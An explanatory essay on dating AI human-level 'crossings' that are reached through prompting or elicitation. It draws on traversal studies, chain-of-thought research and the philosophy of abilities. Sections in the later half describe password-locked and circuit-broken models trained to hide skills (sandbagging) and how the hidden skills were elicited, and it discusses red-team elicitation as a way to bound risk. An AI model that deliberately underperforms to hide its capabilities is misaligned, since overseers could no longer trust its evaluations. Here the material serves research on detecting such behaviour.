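# Should a human-level crossing unlocked by prompting be backdated to the underlying model?

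## What a crossing is, and what it means to backdate one

People who track the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) often record the date on which a machine first did as well as a human at some task, such as playing chess or naming the object in a photograph. For most of the field's history this date needed little interpretation. Somebody built a program for the task and entered it in a match or contest, and it either beat the human mark or fell short. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words, have made the date harder to determine. Researchers have sometimes taken a model that scored below people on a test and raised its score above theirs by changing only the wording of the request. The model's training may have ended months or years earlier. Did the model reach human level when the researchers found the wording, or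 when its training ended?

### The human range

A claim about "human level" is vague unless it specifies which humans. The *human range* on a task is the span from a stated low human level, such as a beginner's, to a stated high one, such as an expert's. A *crossing* is the first time an AI system scores above a stated human level on a stated test. A *traversal curve* plots the best AI performance on a task against time, showing how long machines took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

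Such a reading takes more judgement than it seems to, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) illustrates. It is one of a small research group's case studies in the history of AI progress. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and the test allows five guesses at each photograph's category. To set the low human level, the group tested five untrained people, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. For the high level, it used a person who had practised on a few hundred images and learned many of the categories, and who had a 5.1% error rate. AlexNet, a neural network that won the yearly ImageNet contest in 2012, passed the untrained level with an error rate of 15.3%. Another network reached about 4.5% in 2015, so crossing the human range took three years.

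Both ends of that range are uncertain. The best of the five untrained people had an error rate of only 11%, which AlexNet did not match, so a stricter definition of "beginner" would make the traversal start later and take even less time. The top end is based on one annotator, who labelled 1,500 images from a different part of the collection than the images used for the 4.5% figure.

The figure for the board game Go is very different. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. The end date is fairly firm, because the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. The start date is uncertain because early Go programs did not enter human tournaments and had no ratings. Informed guesses suggest only that they played better than beginners by 1987. They may have done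 so much earlier, so 30 years is a minimum.

Other games also took decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), on a computer strategy game, gives about 21. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the longest time, about 49 years. It uses Elo ratings, a points system based on wins and losses, and runs from a program rated around 800 in 1957 to one rated 2902 in 2006. AI Impacts chose 2006 as the end date rather than 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not show that the machine had the higher rating. Many people would have chosen 1997, so the choice of criterion moved this crossing by nine years, without any question of hidden abilities.

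Programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started near the top of the human performance range. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, estimates that they took around ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the two systems that mark the start and end date from 1996 and late 2016, which looks more like twenty.

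Why would anyone want these numbers? Some writers have argued that the distance between a dull person and a genius is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, so that AI should pass through it almost at once. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets the slow traversals in games against that view, while conceding that most of the cases are board games and that other tasks may behave differently. (AI Impacts itself warns that the page may be out of date.)

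Recent traversals have been faster. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that where AI has passed experts, the climb from well below them has repeatedly taken one to two years. Their clearest example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023 experts with doctoral training scored 65% on it and the best model 39%; within roughly a year models had passed the experts. Margondai and colleagues discount many such results because test questions leak into training data, but they think the crossings on better-protected tests are valid. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places AI models and groups of people on one scale according to their scores on technical and scientific tests. On that scale the best models passed the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist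 in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. These dates come from a straight line fitted to the scores of leading models, and most of the human groups contribute only two to four data points, so the order is more reliable than the exact months. Still, if the whole traversal takes two or three years, moving one end by a year matters a great deal, while in Go the same shift would be small compared with the uncertainty about the 1980s.

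### Training a model and prompting it

The AI Impacts studies all date a crossing by when it was demonstrated, in a contest, a match or a published score. Readers need a rough idea of how language models are made and then used to see why someone might want to date their crossings differently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months and uses most of the computing power, a developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text while an algorithm adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing text, including questions, but has not been trained specifically to give helpful answers, so the developer usually trains it further. *Instruction tuning* is further training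 to follow instructions, using demonstrations of good answers or human judgements of which answers are better.

A *checkpoint* is one saved set of a model's weights. Instruction tuning changes the weights, so a base model and its tuned versions are different checkpoints, even when they have the same size and nearly the same name. Much of the argument about backdating goes wrong because people say "GPT-3" when they mean one of several checkpoints.

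Once training has stopped, users can still change what they get out of a checkpoint by changing the *prompt*, the text they give it. A *few-shot* prompt contains a few worked examples of the task before the real question. A *zero-shot* prompt contains no examples, only the question and perhaps an instruction. In *chain-of-thought prompting* the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with worked examples, and illustrated it with a pair of prompts that go, slightly shortened, like this:

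| | Standard few-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| What the model wrote for a new question: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have now? | The answer is 27. | 23 − 20 = 3. They bought 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

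The two prompts differ only in the working added to the tennis-ball example. On GSM8K, a set of school-style mathematics word problems, this addition more than doubled the scores of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tried.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that the worked examples were optional by giving none and adding the words "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their procedure calls the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then, with that reasoning pasted into the prompt, to produce the final answer. A *scaffold* (or harness) is a program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a calculator or a web browser, or selects among its outputs. The two-call procedure is a very small scaffold, and modern ones can run a model for hours.

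*Elicitation* means getting better performance from a trained model by prompting, drawing many samples, scaffolding, or light tuning. An *elicitation-unlocked crossing* is one reached through a new way of using an existing model. For example, PaLM, a large Google model, outscored an unaided sports enthusiast when it was given chain-of-thought prompts. These crossings are unlikely to become rarer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

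### Three targets for one crossing

*Backdating* a crossing means moving its date from the demonstration to when training ended for a model that, on this view, already had the capability. The time between the two dates is the *elicitation lag*. Backdating covers more than one proposal, because "a model that already had the capability" can refer to three different things. An invented timeline shows how far apart in time they can be.

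Suppose a laboratory finishes training a modest base model, Alder, in March 2020 and a much larger one, Birch, in January 2021. It then instruction-tunes Birch and saves the result as Birch-Instruct in October 2021. On a test where the stated human level is 80 points, Birch-Instruct scores 62 with an ordinary prompt. In June 2022 a researcher tries a chain-of-thought prompt on Birch-Instruct, and the model scores 86. Nobody has tried that prompt on Birch or Alder.

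| Where the crossing goes | Date | Elicitation lag | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstration (no backdating) | June 2022 | none | Birch-Instruct scored above 80 |
| (a) The exact checkpoint in the demonstration, Birch-Instruct | October 2021 | 8 months | The same weights would have scored above 80 with the same prompt |
| (b) The base model beneath that checkpoint, Birch | January 2021 | 17 months | Birch would have scored above 80 before any tuning |
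| (c) An earlier or smaller model that nobody tried with the technique, Alder | March 2020 | 27 months | Alder would have scored above 80 with the new prompt |

This one crossing therefore has four candidate dates, spread over more than two years. Backdating it to Birch-Instruct carries little risk, because the model had the same weights in October 2021 as when it scored 86 in June 2022. The same prompt would have produced the same score eight months earlier under the same test conditions, apart from sampling randomness. Backdating it to Birch or Alder is riskier, because no one has run either model's weights on the test with the new prompt.

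Evidence about instruction tuning affects whether a crossing can be backdated to the base model. Wei and colleagues state that they fine-tuned no language models, but this doesn't quite show that pretraining alone produced the ability, as people sometimes assume. By their own account, the GPT-3 models they used were presumably InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had already instruction-tuned. Their results therefore support a date at the end of the tuned checkpoint's training and leave open what the base model could have done. Comparing a base model with its tuned version under the same prompt would help, and Kojima and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 models separately from the instruction-tuned ones. If Birch fails with the chain-of-thought prompt, the January 2021 date loses most of its support, but the October 2021 date is unaffected because the tuning was done by then.

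Alder's case depends on scale. A *scale threshold* is the model size, or amount of training computation, below which a technique gives no gain. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than with ordinary prompts. If Alder is far below such a threshold, the new prompt would probably have done nothing for it in 2020, and March 2020 is the wrong date. This is no reason to doubt Birch-Instruct, which was evidently large enough. An older model the size of Birch might also clear the threshold, but someone would have to run it to find out.

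Real cases do not always fit the timeline neatly. When the demonstration uses a base model directly, the demonstrated checkpoint is the base model, so two of the dates are the same. When the new technique includes light tuning, the checkpoint that passes the test is new. Dating the crossing to that checkpoint gives almost no lag, and the dispute shifts to the weights from which the tuning started. Records can also be incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers in general disclose little about how they build their most advanced models, so a historian may know when a model came out but not when its training ended. Using the release date instead makes the lag look shorter than it was.

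So neither instruction tuning nor a scale threshold can refute backdating the crossing to the exact checkpoint used in the demonstration. Someone who rejects that date has to argue instead that the prompt supplied part of the skill, or that a score should not count as something the model could do if nobody at the time had the prompt needed to obtain it.

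## What it means for a model to have a capability before anyone has shown it

Birch-Instruct, the tuned model in the invented timeline, scored 86 in June 2022 with weights that had not changed since October 2021. Two people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about whether it could have passed the 80-point mark in October 2021, because "could" leaves open which facts to hold fixed.

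Lewis (1976) argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that to say something can happen is to say that its happening is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which ones. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he, unlike an ape, had a suitable larynx and nervous system, but not in the sense that he had learned the language. Both statements are true, and the mistake is to switch from one set of facts to the other in the middle of an argument. Similarly, Birch-Instruct could score 86 in October 2021 if we consider only its weights, but not if we also consider which prompts anyone had thought of by then.

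Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that logical compatibility is too weak. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, so this test doesn't give Lewis the result he wanted in the Finnish example. The same problem affects backdating. Nobody had thought of the new prompt in October 2021, but it was logically possible for somebody to type it by luck. So anyone who says that the model "couldn't" do it has to say how unlikely success was or how many resources it would have taken, and where the limit is for each.

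The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) describes a trained tennis player, miles from any court, who has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, which requires a ball, a racquet and a place to stand. In October 2021 Birch-Instruct was arguably like the player without a racquet. The encyclopedia also describes *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal make-up, so exact duplicates always share them. A stored checkpoint, unlike a person, is an exact duplicate of its earlier self. If a capability is a narrow ability of the weights, Birch-Instruct had it from the day its training ended.

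### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

According to an old conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this analysis to language models. They want to improve on a simpler idea, which they think most machine-learning researchers hold, that a model can do a task if it reliably does the task in at least some conditions.

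"Conditions" covers almost everything outside the weights. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. They treat the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores and the program that splits text into tokens as background conditions. They compare these conditions to the light in a room where an expert is telling real Ming vases from forgeries. Bad light hurts the expert's *performance* but doesn't change his *competence*, the underlying skill.

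The simpler idea also counts successes that happen for the wrong reason. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model would output the correct answer every time, but it wouldn't be adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across questions of the relevant kind when the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task.

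They call being directed at the task "trying", and the word implies nothing about effort or intentions. In the behavioural test they propose, the output should change when a tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it wasn't trying to add. A model can also try and fail, if its answers are wrong but pass both parts of the test.

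The tester writes many questions, puts them to the model under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how often the rest are right. If the model reliably succeeds under even one set of conditions, it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin want testers to choose the test for trying beforehand and to be cautious when few outputs pass it.

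Harding and Sharadin also accept evidence other than the behavioural test. That test can't distinguish two procedures that give the same output on every question, and for a task such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. It may therefore be necessary to look inside the model. If a model learns a task through fine-tuning with very little further computation, that is indirect evidence that it already had the capability. It is only indirect because they treat the tuned model and the original as two different models.

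This analysis supports backdating to the exact checkpoint. According to Harding and Sharadin, chain-of-thought prompting doesn't affect whether a model tries, only how likely it is to succeed when it does. Birch-Instruct was presumably trying when it scored 62 with the ordinary prompt, and still trying when it scored 86. The analysis requires success under only one good set of conditions, so if a score above 80 counts as success, the model had the capability in October 2021.

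Harding and Sharadin think that when a scaffold becomes especially complex, it is appropriate to treat the model and scaffold together as a new model. A historian who follows them would date a crossing that depends on such a scaffold to when the scaffold was built. They don't say how complex the scaffold must be, which is a serious gap when applying their view to modern scaffolds.

The conditional analysis also has an old problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that some newer theories, which treat ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, inherit some of the older analysis's problems. The equivalent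 for language models would be tuning so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt a harmful task. (Password-locked models, which researchers train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, are a milder laboratory version.) Harding and Sharadin concede that such thorough tuning would seem to have removed the capability, even if the conditional remained true. Their possible repair is to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model. They measure availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as that action, which again raises the question of how unlikely is too unlikely.

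### Shown, reachable or learnable

A stricter reading counts only *demonstrated performance*. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives a careful version of this reading, defining a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions. A single failed question is weak evidence because the failure may come from ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer, and a benchmark's name is no evidence at all. If the pattern has to be observed before it counts, Birch-Instruct gained a capability in June 2022 even though its weights did not change. That accurately describes what people knew, though it sounds odd as a description of the weights.

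On a looser reading, a model has a capability if some prompt, known or not, would have produced the performance. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines a single output as *reachable* from a starting text if some added input of a given number of tokens steers the model to it. The limit on length is essential. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that a well-trained model has a non-zero chance of producing any meaningful sentence, so it is more useful to ask what a user can bring about almost surely with a prompt of limited length, found in a limited time such as one working day. A definition used for dating capabilities should also limit the number of samples and the compute used on each question.

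The loosest reading is *learnability*, on which a model has a capability if a little more training would produce it. In this sense, Lewis could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't. This reading also needs a limit, and knowing which training method was used isn't enough to set one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations may give a model behaviours it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, may only make existing behaviours more frequent.

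The amount of information in the training data is a better limit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of it the model absorbs. Before the model learns from each example, we calculate how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer given the model's current predictions. We then add these up and subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same answers. Suppose a base model can already sort film reviews into good and bad, but doesn't know which of two labels the tester uses for which. One bit is enough to fix this. Now suppose it has to memorise the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions on which it would otherwise guess. This takes 2,000 bits, and it seems fair to say that the training taught it the answers.

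In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish reachability from learnability. They call a capability *present* if the model's average score across a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so under small changes of wording. They call it *latent* if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. They call it *absent* if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Someone who backdates a capability because the model could learn it may therefore be crediting the model with a capability that is absent by this definition.

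Their experiments show what "latent" can include. They ran Qwen1.5-14B with and without a chain-of-thought prompt and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. They then translated this difference into the internal space of the 7-billion-parameter version and added it as that model ran. The smaller model's accuracy on the MATH problem set rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any chain-of-thought prompt. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.2% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

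Balasubramanian and colleagues think the smaller model had this capability all along, because steering seemed to make already available lines of reasoning more likely. The added pattern was also the same for every problem, so it can't have contained the answers. But it came from a larger model, and the researchers chose its strength and other settings by trying many combinations on held-out questions. In another experiment the pattern came from comparing a base model with its post-trained version, so somebody had to train the skill into one model before anyone could unlock it in another. The definition puts no limit on this outside help. When a capability is called "latent", a historian therefore has reason to ask what it took to bring it out, and when that became possible.

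The definition of "present" is also awkward because the average depends on which prompts are included. If testers in 2021 used only ordinary prompts, Birch-Instruct lacked the capability by this measure. If chain-of-thought prompts later became standard, the same weights would have it, and the date would mark a change in people's prompting habits.

### Four hard cases

The readings disagree most on cases where a model succeeds with a lot of help or luck.

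| Case | Demonstrated performance | Conditional analysis | Reachable within a budget | Learnable with a little training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains the answer | Yes, unless the test rules forbid it | No, the model is copying | Yes, unless one prompt has to serve for unseen questions | Yes, if the training data may contain the answers |
| The prompt contains the whole algorithm | Yes, once someone has shown it | Yes, if the model follows it reliably | Yes, if the algorithm fits the length limit | Likely, if short training can replace the prompt |
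| One success in a million samples | No, there is no stable pattern | No, if the model was trying every time | Only with millions of samples and a way to spot the right one | Unclear without a training run |
| Success in one odd format only | Yes, for that format | Depends on whether the tester holds the format fixed | Yes, if people could find the format | Likely, if the format is the only obstacle |

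Limiting a prompt's length does little to keep the answers out of it. The answer key to a test of 1,000 four-choice questions is 1,000 letters, about half a page, so the writer has to finish the prompt before seeing the test questions. The behavioural test for trying can also mislead. Suppose a program inserts the correct sum into every prompt before the model sees it. If the tester changes 23 to 24 and lets the program write a fresh prompt, the inserted sum changes too, and the model appears to be adding. The tester has to change the number in the finished prompt and leave the inserted sum alone.

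A prompt that contains the whole algorithm is a harder case, because the model isn't copying. Suppose the prompt sets out long multiplication in full detail and the model follows it correctly for any pair of numbers. Its output depends on the numbers and not on irrelevant wording, so by the conditional analysis it can multiply. Many people would say instead that it can follow instructions and that the prompt's author knew how to multiply. One test is to replace the algorithm with one for an invented operation. If the model does equally well, the skill it brought was following procedures.

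*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to report such results without deciding what to call them. It separates *natural* capability, the success rate with no help from the tester, from *intrinsic* capability, the success rate when the tester supplies the correct results of the earlier steps. A third measure is how far false results for those steps mislead the model. If a crossing appears only when the prompt supplies the intermediate results, the model hasn't done the whole task itself. By contrast, the zero-shot instruction of Kojima and colleagues is identical for every question and contains no mathematics, so it's very hard to argue that the skill came from the prompt.

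In an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime but still lacks the ability to hit it. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random. UNIFORM might write anything that a language model writes, yet it can do almost nothing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the success rate within a computing budget. Below the lower one, which is near zero, success is effectively impossible, and above the higher one, the model solves the task reliably. A model that succeeds once in a million samples is far below any sensible threshold for reliability, but whether success counts as effectively impossible depends on the budget.

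It also depends on the task. If the answer is a six-digit code, a program that prints random digits succeeds once in a million tries, so the model has shown nothing. If the answer is a working 50-line computer program, random typing would essentially never produce it, and one success in a million is evidence that training had taught the model a good deal. What someone could do with the model is yet another matter. It would take about three million samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and the user would need an automatic check, such as running the program, to find it among the failures. With such a check, the model and checker together solve the problem at a price. (The share of problems solved within k samples, pass@k, has become central to disputes about reasoning models.)

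The case changes if the model tries only once in a million samples, perhaps because tuning has taught it to refuse, but succeeds whenever it tries. The conditional is then true, and the capability is in the weights in a way that it isn't for the darts player. The test for trying can distinguish these models where a raw success rate can't, though Harding and Sharadin would be wary of a verdict based on so few attempts.

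Suppose a model succeeds at a task only in one odd format. Harding and Sharadin cite a milder real case, in which language models did significantly better on a set of abstract puzzles when researchers changed how the text was split into tokens. They think comparisons between models should give each one the conditions that suit it best, even if these look like incantations. But their own test doesn't settle the extreme case. The model passes if the tester treats the format as a fixed background condition, but fails if changing the format counts as an irrelevant change to the question, since the output should then have stayed the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the ability is *local*, meaning that it works only in a narrow range of circumstances. It may still be real, provided the model can handle new questions in the odd format. If it can't, it had probably just memorised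 a page with that wording.

All four cases show why limits matter. With no limit on samples, any model that gives every token some chance can produce every answer. With no limit on further training, even a network with random starting weights "has" whatever it could one day learn. And with no limit on the information in a prompt, the prompt can be a complete program. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a fixed-size Transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The proof doesn't show that any trained language model is like this, but one that was would have every computable capability from the day it was made.

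A general-purpose computer of 1957 could in principle have run the chess program that reached superhuman strength in 2006, given enough memory and time. If the program counts as a prompt, the crossing in chess moves back to 1957 and the 49-year gap that AI Impacts measured disappears, which is not a credible history of computer chess. Backdating is informative only if it gives different tasks different dates. Without limits on the prompt or the computing resources, every task gets the date of the first sufficiently general machine.

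### Which date answers which question

Where to put the limits depends on why someone wants the date. If a researcher wants to know what a given amount of training compute yields, the conditional analysis fits best, because training produces weights and this analysis treats capabilities as belonging to the weights. On this analysis, the crossing should be backdated, but only to when the checkpoint that passed the test finished training. For Birch-Instruct this is October 2021, and the training compute has to include both Birch's pretraining and the later tuning. The extra compute that a chain of thought uses for each answer should be recorded separately.

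A researcher who wants to credit Birch's pretraining alone can show that Birch itself passes with the new prompt. Alternatively, the researcher can use the learnability reading and report how many more examples, or how much more computation, would have been enough to bring Birch to 80 points in January 2021. That figure is useful information about pretraining, but it doesn't count as a crossing by Birch.

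The risk a released model carried depends on what somebody might have got out of it, including somebody who never published the method. For judging that risk, a model should count as having a capability if it could be reached within a given budget, and the budget should match the people one is worried about. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as using a red team, a group hired to look for dangerous uses, to stand in for the real adversaries. A hundred full-time contractors might outdo all the lone terrorists who are likely to try, but no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose later scaffolds and training methods may make an openly released model much more dangerous.

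For open weights, a date meant to reflect risk should be backdated to the release. If the developer had put Birch-Instruct's weights online in December 2021, it would have given up control of an 86-point model that month, although everyone thought it was a 62-point one. The budget should also include some fine-tuning, because people who have the weights can train the model further. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve, so that the developer can respond if the results become dangerous. A later discovery then raises the risk from that point on, and justifies backdating only to the extent that someone might already have found the method unnoticed or stolen the weights.

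The third question is *what people could do with AI at the time*. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what its users can do with it, and they criticise HELM, a large evaluation project, for treating prompts as user behaviour and therefore keeping them the same across models. User behaviour is what matters for this question, though. A company with access to Birch-Instruct in October 2021 could get 62 points from it, and no fact about the weights would have helped the company do better. The crossing should therefore be dated by demonstrated performance, which keeps it at June 2022. The date could be later if the demonstration took place inside a laboratory and outsiders had to wait for the model or the method. It should move earlier only if records show that some users were already getting such scores, in which case those scores are themselves an earlier demonstration and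 no backdating is needed.

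## The argument that the capability was present when training ended

The case for backdating can start from an experiment rather than a theory of ability. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right with an ordinary zero-shot prompt and 78.7% when the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Since five added words made the difference, it is natural to think the model had the ability all along.

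Spelled out, that thought is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights did not change between the failure and the success.
2. The technique supplied no knowledge of the task.
3. A capability belongs to the weights.
4. So the capability dates from training.

If the weights stayed the same and the prompt brought no arithmetic with it, whatever skill the success required must have been in the weights since training ended. (Strictly, this gives only the latest possible date, because a checkpoint saved halfway through training might have passed as well.)

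Wei and colleagues similarly concluded from their own results that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones, so the first score showed only that the model could do at least that well. This claim is weaker than the argument for backdating. It implies that a low score doesn't prove inability, but it doesn't explain where the extra 39 points came from.

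### The same weights, before and after

Researchers who have a model's weights can check that they haven't changed, but those who use a model over the internet have to trust the company that runs it. Kojima and colleagues did most of their GPT-3 experiments in April and May 2022, but tested misleading and irrelevant sentences in place of the helpful one in August. If OpenAI had replaced the model in between, the comparison would have been invalid. Nothing suggests that it did, and several of the August scores are close to the 17.7% from the spring, as expected if the model was unchanged.

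Backdating would move the 78.7% score by about eleven months at most. According to Kojima and colleagues, the tuning data for text-davinci-002 ran up to June 2021, and the checkpoint can't be older than that.

### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

A model can fail a test even though its weights contain everything needed to pass. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with models trained to imitate a much weaker model whenever a password is missing. In the programming experiment, a version of Deepseek 7B learned to imitate the poor code of Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size. An outsider who tried only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that the locked model was a bad programmer.

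Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good demonstration often restored most of it, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this quick recovery suggests the ability was already there. A failed recovery is less informative, because the method can fail even when the ability is present. When the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, the locked model had to produce some decent attempts for the training to work. On hard mathematics problems, a model that imitated Pythia-1B produced too few.

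These experiments prove that hidden capabilities are possible, but not that text-davinci-002 had one. Greenblatt and colleagues knew what capabilities their models had because they had put them there, and they could use the password to check. As far as anyone knows, nobody trained text-davinci-002 to do badly at arithmetic, and it has no password to try. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that capabilities hidden by accident may be less prominent inside a model than deliberately trained ones, and so harder to bring out.

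Later work has tried to make the laboratory cases harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that password-locked models are easy to unlock, so a method that succeeds on them may not be strong. But locking a model more thoroughly may destroy the capability instead of hiding it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a "circuit-broken" model, in which a missing password changes the internal activity as well as the output. Supplying the first few words of the model's answer partly restores the suppressed ability.

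With a naturally trained model, the main sign of a hidden capability is that some technique brought it out. Whether this shows that the capability was present when training ended depends on what the technique contributed.

### What one added sentence contributed

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

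Kojima and colleagues' sentence easily meets this standard. They compared 16 sentences on MultiArith, of which these are a selection:

| Words added after the question | Score of text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
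| (nothing) | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

All nine sentences that encouraged reasoning scored at least 45.7%, and the seven misleading or irrelevant ones scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. So the added words had to get the model to write out its working, but none of them contained any arithmetic, and "First," did nearly as well as the best sentence. The best sentence also raised the score of PaLM, another company's model, from 25.5% to 66.1% on the same test.

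The sentence does contain useful advice, to break a problem into steps, but an examiner could print that advice at the top of any paper without being accused of helping with the mathematics. The advice wasn't new, either. Kojima and colleagues note that Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had already shown in 2021 that "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" helped with a simple arithmetic problem, though they hadn't measured its effect across many tasks. Reynolds and McDonell's sentence scores 72.2% on text-davinci-002. A prompt that would have worked had therefore been published well before the experiments of spring 2022, which weakens the complaint that nobody at the time could have got the better score.

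Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, left even the advice out of the prompt. The software that runs a language model often picks the most likely next token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most likely first tokens of the answer and let the model continue from each in the usual way, which gave ten answers to every question. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, when every second glass costs 60% of that. The most likely first token led straight to a wrong answer, $60, while the tenth most likely led to a written calculation and the right answer, $64.

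They also needed a way to choose among the ten answers without knowing which was right. For each token in the final answer, they subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, and averaged these differences. The average was 0.029 for the $60 answer above and 0.994 for the $64 answer. When they checked 100 questions by hand, the answer with the largest average difference came with written-out working 88% of the time.

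This method raised the pretrained PaLM-2 Large model's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, with only a plain question-and-answer prompt. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because the model strongly tended to begin with a direct answer. Wang and Zhou suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining text, in which most questions are simple enough to answer immediately.

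This is the best evidence that the technique supplied no knowledge of the task. The weights already made some continuations with correct working fairly likely, and the rule for choosing between continuations contains no mathematics. The evidence has a clear limit, though, because on artificial puzzles of adjustable difficulty, the model could find correct working when the solution took one or two steps but began to struggle at three or more.

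### What eight worked examples contributed

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompts are more suspicious, because they contain solved problems. Wei and colleagues wrote eight of these solutions by hand and used the same eight for four of their five mathematics tests. The examples therefore can't have contained the answers to the test questions, but could have contained a method.

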